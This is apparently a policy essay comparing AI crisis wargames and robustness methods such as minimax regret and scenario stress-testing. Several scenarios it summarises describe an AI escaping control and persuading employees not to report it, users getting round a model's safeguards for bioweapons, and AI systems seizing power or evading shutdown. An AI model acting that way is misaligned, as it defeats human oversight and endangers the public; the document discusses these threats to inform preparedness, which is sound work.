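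Root finds that repeating the interaction makes competition worse, while *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds conditions under which restraint can last. In the second model, states can choose to make their own industries transparent, which may explain part of the difference. That paper argues that a state can't prove it is keeping an agreement if it can't see what its own companies are doing. It recommends registers of computing power, licences, facility inspections and incident reporting. It also favours verification methods that do not expose sensitive information.

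These recommendations strengthen the case for making government visibility into AI development the first priority, at least domestically. A president needs to know what American companies can do whether the goal is to race or to sign a treaty, and would also need to be able to show other countries this information for a treaty.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a course between racing and restriction. They want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops and keeping its long-term options open. This fits well with stronger infrastructure and early warning, which don't require anyone to predict who will win the race. It offers less help to the players in Cyber Surprise, who had to decide within days what to do with access they were about to lose.

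### Secrecy, trust and a company with two roles

Under the framework, the government would work closely with AI companies and also try to win the public's trust, but these aims can interfere with each other. Players in Two Moonshots considered giving companies classified data. RAND recommends that the government and AI developers form partnerships before a crisis. It also recommends that AI firms make credible safety commitments, so that foreign campaigns have less distrust to exploit. People would have trouble judging whether a commitment was credible if the test results were secret. If a newspaper then revealed a classified arrangement with a company that was replacing workers, China could exploit the public's distrust without making anything up.

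Full publicity also has dangers, because a published account of how an AI model designed a virus could help groups trying to make another. A sensible rule might be to disclose that an agreement exists, what it covers and who oversees it, but to keep technical details and evidence gathered by spies confidential. Courts or a committee of legislators could check the confidential part, although this would not be easy for either during a fast crisis.

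The government may also support a company to keep up with China while examining whether that company's systems are safe. An official who has spent months defending a large subsidy may be reluctant to report that the recipient should stop. It would help to have one office pay for development and another, with its own budget and leadership, carry out the tests.

Some measures recommended for one scenario create the conditions for another. Players in Two Moonshots often favoured investment and looser rules to speed up American AI. Players in the economic games warned that faster adoption could worsen instability at home, while slower adoption could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position. In Societal Warfare, China exploits anger over lost jobs. A government that followed only the advice from Two Moonshots might therefore make the Societal Warfare scenario more likely. This is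 a good reason to read the reports together, and to have one group play both scenarios in sequence, with its earlier decisions still in force.

### Powers that outlast the crisis

A session ends after the players advise the President a second time, so nobody has to decide when the emergency is over. This makes it easy to recommend a strong power and forget about ending it. The players in Two Moonshots who wanted to bypass normal processes only had to explain why speed was necessary, while a real government would have to explain why it was still bypassing them, perhaps a year later.

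The danger is particularly clear in Societal Warfare, where players could not easily tell domestic protest from foreign influence. If officials could remove posts and restrict gatherings when a foreign campaign threatened AI infrastructure, a real campaign might justify the first use. Months later, they could use the same power against a lawful demonstration outside a data centre because some foreign accounts had shared the announcement.

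Each trigger therefore needs a matching rule that ends the emergency. A power could expire after 30 days unless legislators renewed it, and an independent body could review each use. But a legislature might fail to meet during an attack, or might let a necessary power lapse. *Inverted Rook* also warns that response systems built for short disasters could break down in a long emergency. That is a reason to plan for a long crisis under ordinary law instead of repeatedly extending emergency law.

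### Dependence on developers' information

Most of the framework relies on facts that AI companies have and the government doesn't. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency said the government would have limited access to information about an AI's behaviour and would have to get it from the owners or operators of the affected networks. The players also noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector. An attribution team staffed by AI companies might have to decide whether one of those companies' models was responsible.

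RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier AI systems independently instead of relying on companies' reports. Even an honest company may test only for the problems it expects, describe ambiguous results optimistically, or wait for certainty before calling the government. Independent evaluation would require expert staff, enough computing power to run the tests, and legal access to models before release. Testing only the version on sale could miss a more capable one that the company uses internally.

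Independent evaluation would still leave some dependence on the company, which would know far more than the evaluators about how it trained the model. The framework could make honesty less risky by protecting employees who report problems and treating prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment.

### A national security setting

People who play members of the National Security Council naturally ask for intelligence, attribution and ways to respond to an adversary. China is also the rival or the attacker in Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, so we should expect players to spend much of their time on it.

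The setting of an exercise can change the purpose of a familiar policy. After Societal Warfare, RAND recommended support for retraining workers as part of making public trust a national security priority. A security official might consider such a programme successful if protests stopped, even if the workers ended up in worse jobs. The economic games led to proposals that would be unusual in most security meetings, such as pilot programmes for shorter working weeks and a universal basic income.

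Security officials should still take part, because some of these dangers involve hostile states. But their exercises are a poor basis for deciding how much a government should spend on defence against AI-enabled attacks compared with, say, unemployment insurance, because the players never had to make that comparison.

### A simulation from outside RAND

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, provides a partial check from another organisation. The institute ran its simulation on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference and weak infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

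Participants represented different organisations, including the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. Unlike in RAND's usual meeting of presidential advisers, someone could speak for China and the American agencies could pursue different priorities. Participants still had similar difficulty checking intelligence, choosing a proportionate response and coordinating across agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats.

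The workshop modestly supports RAND's findings, because it shows that the difficulties do not come only from RAND's staff or its standard template. But it was a single workshop, its participants heard about the institute's own research on AI risks before the exercise, and its scenario shared many elements with RAND's. The institute also drew no detailed list of measures from it, so it supports RAND's findings about what is missing but not any particular way to supply it.

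One participant, Peter Huang, observed that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, a problem RAND's players would have recognised. He added that it seemed impossible to write one that dealt comprehensively with every possible threat. This is a serious objection to a framework centred on playbooks, because detailed plans for LING MAO, a rogue robot and an engineered virus would be little use in a fourth crisis that nobody had imagined.

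Shorter playbooks for particular tasks would reduce this problem. Several scenarios involve the same tasks, such as getting a company's records, isolating a data centre, warning allies and explaining a power cut. Officials could practise each one separately and combine them as the facts became clearer. Someone would still have to decide which tasks came first, and much of the argument among RAND's players was about this.

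## Do the proposals hold up when different people play?

Most of the measures from RAND's crisis exercises come from Americans advising an American president. A German minister, a trade union or an AI company might want different measures, or accept the same ones on very different terms. A few published exercises have involved other kinds of people, and their results support some of the proposals much better than others.

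### Three ways to change the players

Replication means running the same scenario with new groups to check whether a finding depends on who played. This matters even when the new players have the same interests as the old ones. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how each of them defined AGI. A group with more engineers might use a different definition and recommend a different policy for that reason alone.

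In a stakeholder review, several kinds of people respond to one finished proposal that would affect them. Suppose a proposed law would require AI companies to report any escaped system within 24 hours. An engineer might object that nobody can confirm an escape that quickly, while a hospital manager might ask why the warning goes only to a government office. Both could reject this law even if they support incident reporting in general.

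In a role swap, the players exchange parts and play again. Someone who demanded inspections while playing the government may refuse them when she plays the company. If everyone who plays the company refuses, the refusal probably comes from the company's position rather than one player's stubbornness.

A proposal can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, ten groups of officials might all ask for off switches in delivery robots, then learn from a manufacturer that the switches wouldn't work.

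### Changing one thing at a time

Existing exercises are hard to compare because the country, the scenario and the type of player usually all differ from one exercise to the next. The following invented figures show the share of players who favour restricting AI models.

| | Virus scenario | Cyberattack scenario |
|---|---|---|
| American groups | 40% | 75% |
| French groups | 45% | 80% |

The result was 40% for the virus scenario in America and 80% for the cyberattack scenario in France. The other two results show that the scenario accounts for 35 points of that gap and the country for 5. Organisers who had run only the first two combinations could easily have put the gap down to French attitudes.

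If the result had been 45% for the American groups on the cyberattack and 75% for the French groups on the virus, the change of country would account for 35 points of the difference and the change of scenario for 5. The organisers' two original results would be the same whichever change mattered, so we can't tell from them which one did.

The problem gets worse if the Americans were analysts and the French were ministers. Two countries, two scenarios and two types of player make eight combinations, and few organisers could afford to run each one several times. It is cheaper to vary one factor and keep the other two fixed.

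### One crisis in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe took roughly this approach with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The results, which RAND published in July 2026, come from one scenario and three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet.

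In the scenario, criminals are using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Ministers who want to act against the company must therefore admit their own failure and damage something they regard as a national asset. They also have no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks, so they depend on what the developer chooses to tell them.

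In the first turn, the government can still put some pressure on the developer. The second turn introduces a competing model with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so no company can cut off a criminal who already has it. Even if an agreement with FlowGPT's developer worked as intended, the attackers would switch to the other model.

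This exposes a weakness in any preparedness framework that relies on arrangements with developers. The officials' ideas for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to FlowGPT and simulating attacks on critical infrastructure. Restricting access would do little to protect against FlowGPT's open-weight competitor, but a water company that had found and repaired its weak points would be safer from both models.

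The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for declaring a national crisis, because without thresholds the officials spent time debating what they were facing. They wanted a systematic review of cyberdefences, since they couldn't decide what to protect first without knowing what was exposed. They also wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI, and international arrangements that could start working quickly. They thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence.

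Much of this matches what RAND's American players asked for. The officials also saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers. A ministry that pays for a model can require access to test results in the contract and withhold payment if the company refuses. This lets the government enforce access without a new law, but only for companies that want public money.

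The officials disagreed more about cooperating with other countries. They debated whether to keep threat intelligence within small, trusted groups or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing it widely would help more defenders fix a weakness, but could reveal that weakness to attackers.

The same issues dominated all three sessions, which is fairly good evidence that they don't depend on one country's officials. However, some of them were built into the scenario. Every group had to deal with a national champion, for example, because the organisers had included one. The three countries are also wealthy neighbours in the European Union, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what would happen with players from India or Brazil.

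RAND's main findings pool the sessions, so they show more about what the officials shared than about how they differed. France is home to the AI company Mistral, so French officials might have hesitated longer than Dutch officials before acting against FlowGPT. Comparing when each group first proposed restrictions would help settle this.

The three sessions had between 45 and 60 officials in total, but people who discuss a crisis together influence one another. Statisticians allow for this with a simple formula:

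*effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

where *n* is the total number of people, *m* is the number in each group and *r* measures how similar opinions are within a group, from 0 to 1. With 45 officials in groups of 15 and an assumed *r* of 0.3, the effective number is 45 / 5.2, or about nine. If everyone in each room ended up with the same opinion, it would be three. Private questionnaires before the discussion would give the organisers a better idea of what each official thought independently.

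### What businesses and civil society could add

RAND has also studied organisations outside government, including in its Business and Civil Society scenario. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) consider what these organisations could do about the risks, drawing on five RAND exercises, interviews with people in business and civil society, and a review of existing research.

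They want the companies closest to the technology to manage its technical risks. A leading developer or cloud provider could have a separate risk team, a formal way to escalate warnings, and a written case for why its system is safe. Smaller companies that only use AI could start with less, such as a list of the systems they use, a named executive responsible for them, and a way for staff to override important decisions.

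Cibralic and colleagues also want large customers, investors and insurers to reward safer developers. In a hypothetical case, an insurer covers a developer for losses of up to $500 million and expects a 2% chance of a loss that size each year, so its expected cost is $10 million. If independent testing halves the chance, the expected cost falls by $5 million. The insurer could pass on most of that saving as a discount, and the developer would then be willing to pay $3 million for the tests even if no law required them.

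The same arrangement would do much less to prevent a catastrophe. An accident that caused $50 billion of damage would still cost the insurer only $500 million, the limit of the policy, so the premium gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Market incentives can help with moderate harms that insurers can price, but governments would still have to deal with the worst cases.

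The other role they propose is a social one, in which employers, unions, charities and community organisations could plan for job losses, retrain workers and provide credible information about AI. This makes public trust a concern even without an enemy exploiting distrust, as one did in RAND's Societal Warfare games.

All this concerns what these organisations could contribute, not whether they would accept the proposals from the crisis exercises. A company might appoint an executive to oversee AI risk and still refuse to let officials disconnect its data centre. Cibralic and colleagues also chose actions that are feasible under existing law and market conditions, which makes their proposals easier to start but less likely to include demands that need a new law.

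Employers and unions may also want different things from the same programme. An employer may support retraining because it makes replacing workers less controversial, while a union may want shorter hours or a share of the profits. An exercise that made the two sides negotiate over the gains from automation would show much more about whether both would accept a plan than one that only listed helpful things each could do.

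### The view from Ottawa

Canada is exposed to the risks of advanced AI but, unlike the United States, can't expect to control the leading companies. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives.

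The participants considered five scenarios for 2030 instead of responding to one emergency. The mildest was a stall in AI progress, and the most dangerous was a superintelligence that nobody could control. The hosts had chosen the five from 30 possible combinations of AI capability, human control and the number of leading developers. They favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them.

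In "Hyperpower", one of the five scenarios, a single actor controls a superintelligence. The danger is global tyranny, and a Canadian official has reason to worry about it whether the actor is Chinese, American or a private company. The workshop's recommendations therefore include checks to stop a chief executive, a political leader or a single country from taking control of advanced AI. Players advising an American president have less reason to worry about an American lead.

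Cass-Beggs and da Mota also describe a dilemma over how fast to adopt AI. A country that adopts it too slowly may fall behind economically and militarily, but one that moves too quickly may depend on unreliable systems or gradually hand important decisions to machines. A country that set its own limits would be at a disadvantage if its competitors did not do the same, so even a domestic policy on automation may require an international agreement.

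The boldest recommendation is to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the global risk tolerable. Scientists would estimate the risks and benefits of a proposed system. Political leaders, ideally after consulting citizens, would decide how much risk society should accept. If scientists estimated a 1% chance of disaster, for example, they would have no special authority to decide whether that was low enough.

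Participants also raised help for workers who lose their jobs, including retraining and income support. They suggested protocols to make sabotage and retaliation more predictable between rivals that can't agree on much else. By contrast, players in RAND's Cyber Surprise argued about sabotage within days of learning about a Chinese system, with no agreed limits on either side.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that, if the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, other governments prepare agreements that those powers could join later. Canada and several allies could, for instance, agree on which systems need inspection and practise the inspections among themselves. This could save months if a frightening incident persuaded Washington and Beijing to sign, though the preparation itself would not make either more willing.

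It is hard to tell how much of this comes from Canada's position. The participants discussed uncontrollable superintelligence, and a ban looks more attractive as a response to that than to a cyberattack. They had also received a background paper in advance, and CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, which organised the workshop, exists to advance international governance. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids saying who said what, so readers can't learn whether the industry representatives supported the ban. Giving the same five scenarios to American officials would be a simple way to separate the Canadian viewpoint from the effect of the material.

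### Who played Intelligence Rising?

People informed about AI played in at least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied. Twenty-one of the games took place in the UK. Some were played at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important risks.

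This selection weakens some of the study's findings and strengthens others. Players who already believed that AI could be catastrophic would be unusually open to treaties and shared safety research, so their interest in these proposals is weak evidence of what a typical minister or chief executive would think. But they should also have been unusually willing to delay a dangerous system, and no team did so at the end of a game. A less worried group would probably not have been more cautious.

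Another possible explanation is that informed players knew how stories about an AI race usually go and acted one out. People who had never heard of such a race might invent a different ending, or might believe the facilitator's warning and stop. A few games with local councillors, nurses or small-business owners would help test this, even if the players needed an extra hour to learn the basics.

The portrayal of China is a harder problem. Most of the people playing Chinese leaders were probably Westerners, since so many games took place in the UK and at effective altruism conferences. Their ideas about China affect some of the game's main patterns, such as the close cooperation between the Chinese government and its companies, and the moves against Taiwan. A Chinese official might instead portray a company that is slow to cooperate or two ministries that disagree.

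A role swap could show whether a result comes from the players or from the roles they were given. A group of Chinese players and a group of American players would each play both governments under the same rules. If both groups moved against Taiwan when they played China, the incentives in the game would be the likely cause. If only the American group did, the result would reflect how Americans see China more than the game's incentives.

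Western portrayals are still useful because they are evidence of what Western governments expect and will act on. An American team that expects an attack on Taiwan may prepare for one in ways that alarm Beijing. But these portrayals can't show whether Chinese leaders would believe an American promise to respect China's autonomy.

### Five proposals across the groups

In the table, "support" means participants or the analysts who studied them proposed the measure. "Dispute" means participants were divided over it, or agreed to something similar and often broke the agreement. "No evidence" means the main findings do not settle the matter.

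| Proposal | RAND's American players | European officials | Business and civil society study | Ottawa workshop | Intelligence Rising players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging AI risks independently of developers | Support | Support | No evidence | Support | No evidence |
| Thresholds for action agreed in advance | Support | Support | No evidence | Support | No evidence |
| Limits on the most capable AI | Dispute | Dispute | No evidence | Support | Dispute |
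| Cooperation with rival powers | Dispute | Dispute | No evidence | Support | Dispute |
| Help for displaced workers | Support | No evidence | Support | Support | No evidence |

Independent evaluation and agreed thresholds have the broadest support among people who work on security. But the groups may mean different things by a threshold. The European officials wanted to know when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, while the Ottawa participants wanted to know when an AI system becomes too capable to build without permission. A government could adopt the European version and still be free to build AGI.

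Cooperation with rivals and limits on AI are more divisive, probably because some participants lose much more from them than others. The leading country loses part of its lead under a limit on capability but loses little from an office that tests models. Shenk and colleagues report a related tension in the virus exercises between security and scientific and commercial progress. A pharmaceutical company and an intelligence agency could agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions about the same restriction on a biological model.

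The Ottawa participants may have agreed less than their column suggests, because it draws on a list of recommendations that doesn't show whether everyone supported an idea or only one person suggested it. Support for displaced workers also depends heavily on the subject of the exercise. The European officials were dealing with hackers and had little reason to discuss retraining. Similarly, Intelligence Rising players who didn't address unemployment didn't necessarily oppose helping displaced workers.

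### Who is still missing?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no detailed public account of a comparable exercise in which Chinese officials play their own government. There also seems to be none of an exercise led by a government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, or of one with a representative group of the public. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes an audience of policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Some private sessions may have included people from the missing groups, but nobody can use those sessions to judge the published proposals.

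In India, a small group that met in summer 2025 has built a free online exercise about misinformation during an election. One person can play it alone, which makes it much easier for outsiders to take part. But a solo player doesn't have to win anyone's agreement, and the subject is very different from a race to build AGI.

Officials from poorer countries might argue differently about open-weight models. In the European exercise, the free model was a threat because nobody could control it. A health ministry that couldn't afford a commercial system might already be using a similar free model in its clinics, and would see a ban as the loss of a public service. It might accept controls on dangerous biological or hacking abilities but insist on a safe alternative at a similar price.

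Members of the public could also object to measures that officials find easy to support. Someone who relies on a care robot at home might want to know who would come if the government switched it off. RAND's players discussed civil rights and what the public might do in a crisis, but their guesses about public opinion can't substitute for the public's consent.

Cost explains only part of these gaps. Most governments could afford RAND's short format, and the FlowGPT scenario would need only modest changes for officials in Kenya or Indonesia. Chinese participation is harder to arrange because officials would reveal how they might behave in a real crisis. Retired officials or academics could take part more freely, but they would be less able to say what the current leadership would accept.

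## How can a framework be tested against many possible futures?

A proposal can win the support of every group that plays a scenario and still fail if events take a different course. RAND Europe's FlowGPT exercise included one such change, the arrival of the open-weight model, but an exercise can test only a few because people have to play through each one. Testing a policy against hundreds of futures requires a method that works without players, although it can use the options and concerns that players have raised.

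### Finding where a plan breaks

Stress-testing a policy means changing the assumptions behind it until it fails, amending it, and testing it again. Suppose a government plans to isolate infected data centres, but ministers must meet first, which takes 24 hours. The plan fails if the number of infected machines grows more than a hundredfold in that time. It would work if the number doubled every six hours, growing 16-fold, but fail if it doubled every three hours, growing 256-fold. The threshold is a doubling time of about 3.6 hours.

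An analyst who has found that line only needs to ask whether a doubling time below 3.6 hours is plausible and, if so, how to change the plan. They don't need to predict how fast a real attack would spread. Ministers could authorise operators in advance to isolate a site within four hours, which would work for any doubling time above about 36 minutes. The analyst then tests the new plan against false alarms. Operators who can act without asking may cut off a hospital because of a faulty sensor, so the next version might exempt hospitals. But attackers could hide in the exempt hospitals, so that version needs testing too.

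*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) does part of this for the US federal government, using three written scenarios. In the first, an AI escapes control. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and in a third, users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, employees at the AI company are worried enough to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, along with inspectors based inside the companies.

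Their method ends with identifying gaps and recommending changes, so it doesn't include a second run with the recommended changes in place. A second run could be revealing because the AI in their scenario is good at winning employees' trust and might persuade the worried ones not to call.

### Robust decision making

Analysts can work through three scenarios by hand, but *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a way to use hundreds or even millions. The three RAND researchers designed this method, which they called robust decision making, for deep uncertainty, where analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the different possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. AI policy has all these problems. People who agree that a model is dangerous may disagree about how fast its successors will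 improve, or about how much economic growth they would give up for a safer model.

The analyst first sorts the problem into four parts. Policy levers are what the government can choose, such as how long an isolation order takes. Uncertainties are outside its control, such as how fast the attack spreads. Relationships connect the two, like the doubling rule in the example above. Measures are the standards for judging the result, such as the number of infected machines or hours of lost hospital care. A computer then works through the combinations. People look at where a policy does badly and propose a better one, and the computer searches for futures in which the new policy also fails.

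The aim is to find a policy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. A policy tuned to the most likely forecast can do very badly when the forecast is wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

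In 2003 Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. RAND experts stood in for the various sides of the debate, much as players do in an exercise. The researchers compared near-term strategies, ranging from staying the course to a crash effort, on several measures, including one of human development in rich countries and a greener one for the whole world. No fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that adjust over time. They settled on one with a "safety valve" to limit the cost of cutting emissions. They then looked for the futures in which the safety valve did worst and tested it against a range of surprises.

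The method is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a trusted model of how governments, companies and AI systems would affect one another in a crisis. Lempert and colleagues want the computer to generate plausible futures rather than correct predictions, so the model doesn't have to be as accurate. But if the model leaves out attackers who plant false evidence, they won't appear in any run, however many there are. This is a good reason to combine the method with exercises, where a player may think of planting false evidence.

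### Regret and the three attackers

Regret is the difference between the result of a chosen option and the best result available in the future that occurs. If *L(a, s)* is the loss from option *a* in future *s*, then

*regret(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any option gives in s*

The minimax-regret rule is to find each option's greatest regret, then choose the option with the smallest one. It requires no probabilities, so it suits a government that can't yet tell who attacked it.

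The players in the Robot Insurgency exercise faced roughly the choice in the table below. The losses are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

| Response | State attack | Criminal attack | Uncontrolled AI | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the rival state | 20 (0) | 70 (40) | 90 (70) | 70 |
| Contain the attack jointly with the rival | 80 (60) | 30 (0) | 20 (0) | 60 |
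| Harden and isolate | 45 (25) | 40 (10) | 45 (25) | 25 |

Hardening wins because it is close to the best response in every column, while each of the other two does much worse than the best response in at least one.

The ranking changes if officials have some idea of the cause. Suppose they put the probability of a state attack at 0.1, a criminal attack at 0.1 and an uncontrolled AI at 0.8. Mobilising then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.8 × 90 = 81. Joint containment has an expected loss of 27 and hardening 44.5, so joint containment is clearly the best option.

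Which rule to follow depends on how far officials trust those probabilities, and they can check how accurate the probabilities need to be. If the chance of a criminal attack stays at 10%, joint containment has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of a state attack is below about 39%. Hardening is best from there to about 62%, and mobilising is best above that. Officials who disagree about whether the chance of a state attack is 5% or 25% don't need to settle the question, because joint containment is the best choice at both figures.

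### What attribution is worth

The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of knowing who the attacker is. A government that always knew would pick the best response each time and expect to lose 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 21, which is 6 less than if it chose joint containment without knowing. Attribution is worth much more when officials have little idea who is responsible. If the three causes were equally likely, joint containment and hardening would tie at an expected loss of about 43.3, and perfect attribution would reduce that to 23.3, a saving of 20.

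In this example, the government only needs to know whether a state is behind the attack, because joint containment is the best response to both criminals and an uncontrolled AI. An attribution team could save time by answering that question first.

A real team would also make mistakes. Suppose it names the right cause 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, and the AI is again the likely culprit. If the government mobilises whenever the team blames the state, its expected loss is 28.2, slightly worse than if it ignored the team and contained the attack jointly. This is because an AI attack was so much more likely from the start that more than half of the accusations against the state would be false. If it responds to an accusation by hardening instead, its expected loss falls to 26.3. A playbook would therefore need to specify how reliable a finding must be before the government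 mobilises.

### Whose losses, and which options?

Other people could reasonably put different numbers in the table. A smaller country with no military quarrel with the rival may think that cooperating with it by mistake would mean a loss of 40 rather than 80. Its greatest regret from joint containment would then be 20, so it would choose that over hardening even without knowing anything about the attacker. A hospital network that loses its records whenever officials isolate a data centre might add 40 to every loss in the hardening row. Its greatest regret from hardening would then be 65, so it would choose joint containment, where the greatest regret is 60.

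Lempert and colleagues judge a strategy by the parties' many value systems. A policy that does well by all of them has a much better claim to be robust than one that does well only by the government's own. Evidence from different player groups can show which value systems to test.

Real estimates also vary with people's attitudes. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a future in which AI assists people with one in which it works autonomously. To justify giving up the autonomous version through 2045, other benefits such as safety or stability would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how people feel about risk.

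The course of action that minimax regret selects can even depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose hardening is unavailable, so joint containment wins with a greatest regret of 60, against 70 for mobilising. If an all-out cyberattack on the rival state is added, with losses of 5, 95 and 100, its greatest regret is 80, the worst of the three options. But its loss of only 5 against a state attacker raises the greatest regret for joint containment to 75, so mobilising wins. Anyone who scores the courses of action from RAND's exercises should therefore check whether removing one changes the winner.

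### Which futures belong in the test?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its set of AI futures between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors that could change an important policy decision, narrowed them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

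Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

This is more systematic than most scenario writing, but the choice of which combinations to discard matters a lot, since ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of them. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered those futures unlikely. That makes sense if the aim is to prepare officials for trouble. However, anyone who tested a ban on open-weight models against the remaining futures would see what the ban prevents but not the benefits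 lost when the models are harmless.

CFG's method produces scenarios but doesn't score how policies would perform in them. The next table is a rough first attempt to do so, using two measures that came up in RAND's exercises. The judgements are illustrative and are not CFG's.

| CFG's future | Access agreements with leading developers | Backups for power, water and hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised Mayhem: AI-driven cyberattacks | Little help if attackers run models that no company controls | A lot of help |
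| Silicon Blackmail: a few private companies dominate AI | Little help if a company can refuse access | Little help |
| Hot War: an invasion of Taiwan disrupts chip supplies | Some help in judging what each side's AI can do | Some help, but replacement parts may be scarce |
| Loss of Control: AI systems try to consolidate power | Helpful early, if the tests reveal the danger | Extra time, but no solution |

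The agreements do badly in Silicon Blackmail because companies have too much control over AI, and in Decentralised Mayhem because companies may have too little. Making access a legal duty would help only in Silicon Blackmail, so the amended framework would still need the backups.

### Eight futures from RAND

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, built eight futures from two questions: whether one actor or several lead the development of AGI, and whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. They chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, and revised the scenarios after interviewing 26 experts. They also drew on assumption-based planning, an older RAND method for identifying a plan's assumptions and the signs that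 one is failing.

The lists of assumptions are particularly useful for testing policies, because the same export controls can support American leadership in one future and push the world towards war in another. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States and its allies deny advanced chips to their adversaries and stay ahead. This works only if the allies cooperate, a country close behind cannot catch up, and developers can keep AGI under control. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", denying China chips helps persuade it that it is falling behind for good, and China may threaten military action against Taiwan.

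Pavel and colleagues don't offer specific policy recommendations based on the assumptions, but in their conclusion they call investment in American AI leadership a foundational strategy across multiple favourable scenarios. A test of robustness has to include unfavourable scenarios too. In "The AGI Coup", companies race ahead with weak safeguards until AI systems take control, and more investment in the race could easily make that worse. Pavel and colleagues also suggest that safety work may be necessary whatever happens between states, which is easier to defend.

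The eight futures would also need rebuilding before anyone could use them as a test. The second question is about the outcome, so each story settles in advance whether the United States gains or loses, and no policy can change that. CFG's set has a milder version of this problem. One of its nine questions is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI, which might itself be the goal of a policy. An analyst could treat such an agreement as a policy choice and let the model or the players determine what follows.

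### Strategies argued to be robust

Frelinger and Mueller recommend their AGI Rideout strategy whatever course AGI takes. The strategy would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Mazarr, a RAND colleague, proposes something similar in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He is responding to a proposal that states should deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Under his plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little.

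This last idea, hiding and dispersing data centres, helps in one of the eight futures but could increase the danger in another. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, it offers good protection because China would have less to gain from striking the sites. In The AGI Coup, it could give uncontrolled AI systems more places to run and make them harder to shut down. An amended version might include a secret register of the sites and a separate way to cut power to each one, but a spy who copied the register would undo much of the protection.

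Mazarr's case also depends on superintelligence emerging gradually and unevenly, with no single step that gives one country complete dominance. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusion. He presents the strategy as one tentative idea, and someone developing it further could look for signs of that threshold, such as a model that suddenly improves in many unrelated fields.

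Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement at a more general level. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living alongside it in which people keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough for them to build that way of living. Editors at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the paper's emphasis on agency and on keeping options open, so the idea has at least some appeal in China. But these goals are much easier to agree on than a policy, because someone who wants to win the race and someone who wants to pause it can both say they are protecting stability.

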